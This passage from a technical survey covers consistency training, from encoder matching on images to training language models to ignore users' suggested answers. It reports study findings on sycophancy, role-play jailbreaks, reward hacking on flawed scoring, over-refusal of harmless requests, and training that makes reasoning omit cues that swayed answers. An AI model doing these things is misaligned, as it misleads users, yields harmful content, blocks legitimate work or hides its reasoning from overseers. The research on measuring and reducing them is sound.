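During supervised training, encoder matching draws Gaussian noise $\delta$ for each input and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,w(t)\,\|h(x)-h(x+\delta)\|^2.$$

The weight $w(t)$ increases gradually at the start of training. Rajput also rescales $\lambda$ so that the penalty never exceeds a set fraction of the task loss, usually 0.30. At that limit, the penalty makes up 0.30/1.30, or 23 percent, of the total loss. The method must encode every input twice.

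If the noise is small and has covariance $\Sigma$, the average penalty is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|J\delta\|^2=\operatorname{Tr}(J\Sigma J^\top).$$

When the noise is isotropic, $\Sigma$ equals $\sigma^2 I$ and the penalty becomes $\sigma^2\|J\|_F^2$, the Jacobian norm from the drift formula. Rajput proves that no other covariance makes the two penalties equivalent in general.

For the bird encoder at a brightness of 1.5, isotropic noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives a penalty of 0.14, of which 0.05 comes from beak length and 0.09 from background brightness. Noise on the brightness alone gives a penalty of 0.09 and does not penalise the response to beak length. Isotropic noise is a reasonable choice when the nuisance directions are unknown, but it also penalises the useful response, and only the task loss counteracts this.

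The head of Rajput's vision transformer on CIFAR-10 had an estimated maximum slope of about 1.40 with and without matching, so the penalty doesn't seem to have been avoided simply by shrinking the encoder's output.

### Seven tasks

Rajput compared encoder matching with task-only training and virtual adversarial training on seven tasks. Higher scores are better except for the molecules, where the score measures error.

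| Task and score | Task-only | Virtual adversarial | Encoder matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18: accuracy with noise (%) | 40.0 | 65.2 | 80.4 |
| Protein graphs: accuracy with noise (%) | 73.8 | 66.8 | 77.9 |
| Molecular properties: average error | 23.7 | 26.9 | 22.0 |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer: probe accuracy with noise (%) | 52.4 | 67.6 | 72.9 |
| Human pose: joints located correctly (%) | 43.4 | 7.0 | 35.3 |
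| Recognising the same person across photographs (%) | 43.0 | 65.8 | 63.7 |
| Chest X-rays: accuracy under the worst shift (%) | 62.5 | 73.1 | 82.5 |

Encoder matching had the best score on five tasks, but the penalty may explain little of this advantage. Three of those scores come from inputs with the kind of noise the method trains on. For the vision transformer, training on noisy copies without the penalty gave a slightly higher score, 73.7 percent. On the chest X-rays, matching reduced the drift in the network's last stage from 12.68 to 3.34, but training on noisy copies alone reduced it to about the same level. Each score in the table also comes from a single run.

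On human pose, matching reduced accuracy even though it made the representation much more stable. When an obstacle covered 30 percent of the image, the drift was 0.060 with matching and 0.279 with task-only training. Accuracy probably fell because the encoder also responded less to limb position, which it needs for the task.

For molecules, matching worked better with noise on the features that describe each atom than with noise on the atoms' positions, which are relevant to the task. The table reports the score for noise on the features. Both versions use the same formula, so the difference comes entirely from using knowledge of chemistry to choose where to add the noise.

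### From random noise to other changes

Invariance to one strength of noise carries over only partly to another. Rajput trained the CIFAR-10 transformer with matching at six noise levels and tested each version at several levels. The network trained with noise of 0.05 was 46.1 percent accurate on images with noise of 0.20, compared with 69.1 percent for the one trained at 0.20. The reverse mismatch did little harm. The network trained at 0.20 was 78.0 percent accurate on images with noise of 0.05, 1.4 points below the best.

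There is some evidence that the benefit extends to kinds of change not used in training. The protein network was trained with noise on the features of each graph node, but it was also more accurate than the task-only network when Rajput removed connections between nodes (76.4 versus 60.2 percent) or deleted features (71.6 versus 33.0 percent).

The evidence from images is weaker. Blurring lowered the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 transformer trained with matching from 80.5 to 53.1 percent. Under blur and changes in brightness and contrast, the networks trained on noisy copies with and without matching had accuracies within one point of each other. Both beat the task-only network, but they were already about ten points more accurate on clean images, so their lead doesn't necessarily reflect greater invariance.

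Rajput also tried a one-step adversarial attack. When the attack could shift each pixel by up to 1/255, accuracy was 60.7 percent with matching, 57.9 percent with noisy copies alone and 47.3 percent with task-only training. At 4/255, all three methods scored between 44 and 46 percent. The attack may be too weak to measure robustness properly, because the task-only network lost less than one percentage point of accuracy when the limit doubled from 2/255 to 4/255. Virtual adversarial training had the highest accuracy at 1/255 (63.4 percent) but the lowest at 4/255 (23.6 percent). It trained only on small shifts, so the resistance it gained didn't extend to larger ones.

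### Multi-format training

For language models, the altered copies can be the same question in different formats. In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) rewrote 11,842 multiple-choice questions as true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions. They gave each format three wordings and counted a model as solving a format if it answered at least two of them correctly. They fine-tuned the nine-billion-parameter model GLM4-9B on some of the questions and tested it on others.

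| Fine-tuning | Solved in at least one format (%) | Solved in all four (%) | Share of solved fill-in questions also solved in all other formats (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7 | 12.1 | 49 |
| Multiple choice only | 81.6 | 12.1 | 53 |
| All formats for 30% of questions | 90.4 | 17.0 | 61 |
| All formats for every question | 92.2 | 19.6 | 60 |

The multiple-choice control had as many training examples as the 30 percent version, so more training alone doesn't explain the gain. The last column, calculated from the accuracy on each format, shows that the model became more consistent as well as more accurate on the fill-in questions. Choosing the 30 percent of questions whose results varied most between formats raised the share solved in all four formats to 17.8 percent. With Llama-3.1-8B, this method had no clear advantage over random selection.

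Solving a question in all four formats is a demanding standard, partly for reasons other than sensitivity to format. Many questions are harder without answer options for people too, and human annotators found that about 8 percent of the rewrites they checked didn't preserve the original answer.

Model size had a larger effect than this training. An untuned version with 32 billion parameters solved 26.0 percent of the questions in all four formats, and training on every format raised this to 31.1 percent. Such training hardly helped on other questions. On BIG-Bench Hard, a separate set of reasoning problems, it improved the smaller model by 0.9 points on multiple choice, 1.2 on open questions and 0.1 on true-or-false questions.

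### Training models to ignore a user's opinion

A user's stated opinion shouldn't change the answer to a factual question, but models often agree with it, a tendency known as sycophancy. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, developed a way to reduce this without needing the correct answers:

1. Record the model's response $y$ to a question $x$ without the opinion.
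2. Add a sentence suggesting a randomly chosen answer, which gives a new prompt $x_{\text{cue}}$.
3. Fine-tune the model to give the recorded response to the new prompt, by minimising $-\log p(y \mid x_{\text{cue}})$.

Before this training, GPT-3.5-Turbo chose a particular wrong answer 23 percentage points more often when the user suggested it. The training reduced the difference to 3 points. Extra training on the model's own responses to ordinary prompts reduced it only to 16.

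Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared this output training with a method that matches activations:

$$\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\,\|h_{t,l}(x_{\text{cue}})-h^{0}_{t,l}(x)\|^2,$$

where $h_{t,l}$ is the activation vector at token $t$ and layer $l$, and $h^0$ comes from the model before training. This is encoder matching with a cue in place of random noise. It applies only to the tokens at the end of the prompt that both versions share.

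An initial experiment tested whether matching the activations could work. While Gemma 2 2B processed a question with a suggested wrong answer, its activations were replaced with those from the question alone. This raised the share of questions on which the model avoided the wrong answer from 49 to 86 percent. The table gives the same measure after training.

| Model | Before (%) | Output training (%) | Activation training (%) |
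|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 |

Both methods helped the Gemma models about equally, and accuracy on questions without a suggestion never fell by more than 2.5 points. But they changed the models differently. During output training, the distance between Gemma 3 4B's activations with and without the suggestion increased, so its representations became less invariant even as its answers became more so. A probe on those activations might therefore be more sensitive to the user's opinion than before.

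### When the model ignores too much or copies the wrong behaviour

Irpan and colleagues also trained models to refuse harmful requests hidden in role-play or other misleading text. In one test, output training reduced the share of these requests that Gemini 2.5 Flash fulfilled from 67.8 to 2.9 percent, but it also reduced the share of similar-looking harmless requests that the model answered from 98 to 73 percent. After activation training, the model answered 95 percent of the harmless requests but still fulfilled 52 percent of the harmful ones.

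Consistency training also assumes that the model behaves well without the cue. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested models they had deliberately made sycophantic, which violate this assumption. Activation training raised the rate of sycophantic answers by an average of 18.8 percentage points. Output training raised it by an average of 10.0 points, but some runs showed a decrease. Africa and Mani explain that the recorded responses often already contained the bad behaviour, so training reinforced it. The same methods reduced the rate at which models exploited flaws in how a task is scored by about 50 points.

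### Cues that were not in the training data

Chua and colleagues tested their model on eight other cues after training it only on suggested answers. On average, the cues' influence fell from 43 to 27 percentage points, compared with 38 for the control. The influence of a wrongly labelled example in the prompt fell from 36 to 10 points, but the influence of a written argument for a wrong answer fell only from 67 to 59. When the model had to choose the better of two replies, swapping their order changed its choice 51 percent of the time before training and 49 percent after, no better than the control. They suggest that order is harder because the prompt contains no extra text for the model to ignore.

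In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained models using written arguments for wrong answers as the cue, then tested them with five other cues on harder questions. Output training reduced the average influence of these other cues on Llama 3.1 8B but not on GPT-OSS-20B, mainly because GPT-OSS-20B became more likely to defend a wrong answer that the researchers had placed earlier in the conversation.

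In both models, output training also made responses less likely to mention a cue that had changed the answer. The recorded responses come from prompts without the cue, so the training penalises any mention of it. People who check a model's written reasoning for signs of bias would miss more cases as a result.

Imran and colleagues therefore matched only how often the model chooses the suggested answer. If this rate is $p$ with the cue and $p_{\text{ref}}$ without it, each response to the prompt with the cue gets the reward

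$$-(p-p_{\text{ref}})(T-p),$$

where $T$ is 1 if the response chooses the suggested answer and 0 otherwise. With rates of 40 and 5 percent, a response that follows the cue gets −0.21 and one that doesn't gets 0.14. The reward doesn't depend on whether the reasoning mentions the cue.

This reduced the average influence of the untrained cues in both models and mostly preserved mentions of the cue. It worked with only 64 training questions, compared with 2,048 for output training, but estimating the rates took 128 responses to each of two versions of every question.

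### Rewarding regular hidden units

Sheppard and colleagues avoid naming an irrelevant change at all. They reward hidden units for responding in regular patterns, like those in the evolved Picbreeder networks. A second network, which they call a unified factored organizer (UFO), is an autoencoder that compresses the hidden units' responses into a few numbers and then reconstructs them. In one version, the main network minimises

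$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda(t)\,\frac{1}{Kn}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\|\hat r_k-r_k\|^2,$$

where $r_k$ lists the responses of hidden unit $k$ to $n$ inputs and $\hat r_k$ is the reconstruction. Each list has mean 0 and variance 1, so the network can't lower the loss by shrinking its responses. In a symmetrical picture, a pattern that repeats on both sides is easier to compress, so the loss can encourage invariance to reflection without anyone specifying reflection.

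Each training step updates the main network first, with the autoencoder fixed. The autoencoder then trains only on the responses it already reconstructs best. If it trained on all the responses, it would adapt to the irregular ones, and the main network would get a weaker training signal to change them.

Sheppard and colleagues tested this on a small transformer that learned division modulo 97 from half of the 9,312 possible problems. In such tasks, models often memorise the training problems long before they can solve the rest, a delay known as grokking. With weight decay, the best version of the new loss reduced the median number of steps to 99 percent accuracy on unseen problems from 98,000 to 8,000. Without weight decay, the median fell from 1,255,000 steps to 11,000, although two of the eight runs failed. Another version succeeded in only one of eight runs without weight decay. The step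 counts don't include training the autoencoder, and Sheppard and colleagues found the settings by trial and error.

Modular division follows an exact rule, so it suits a loss that rewards regularity, but pictures are less regular. In successful runs, networks trained with this loss to draw a Picbreeder butterfly had more symmetrical hidden units than ordinary training produced, but the quality depended on the random starting weights. Even the successful networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately than the ordinary network did.
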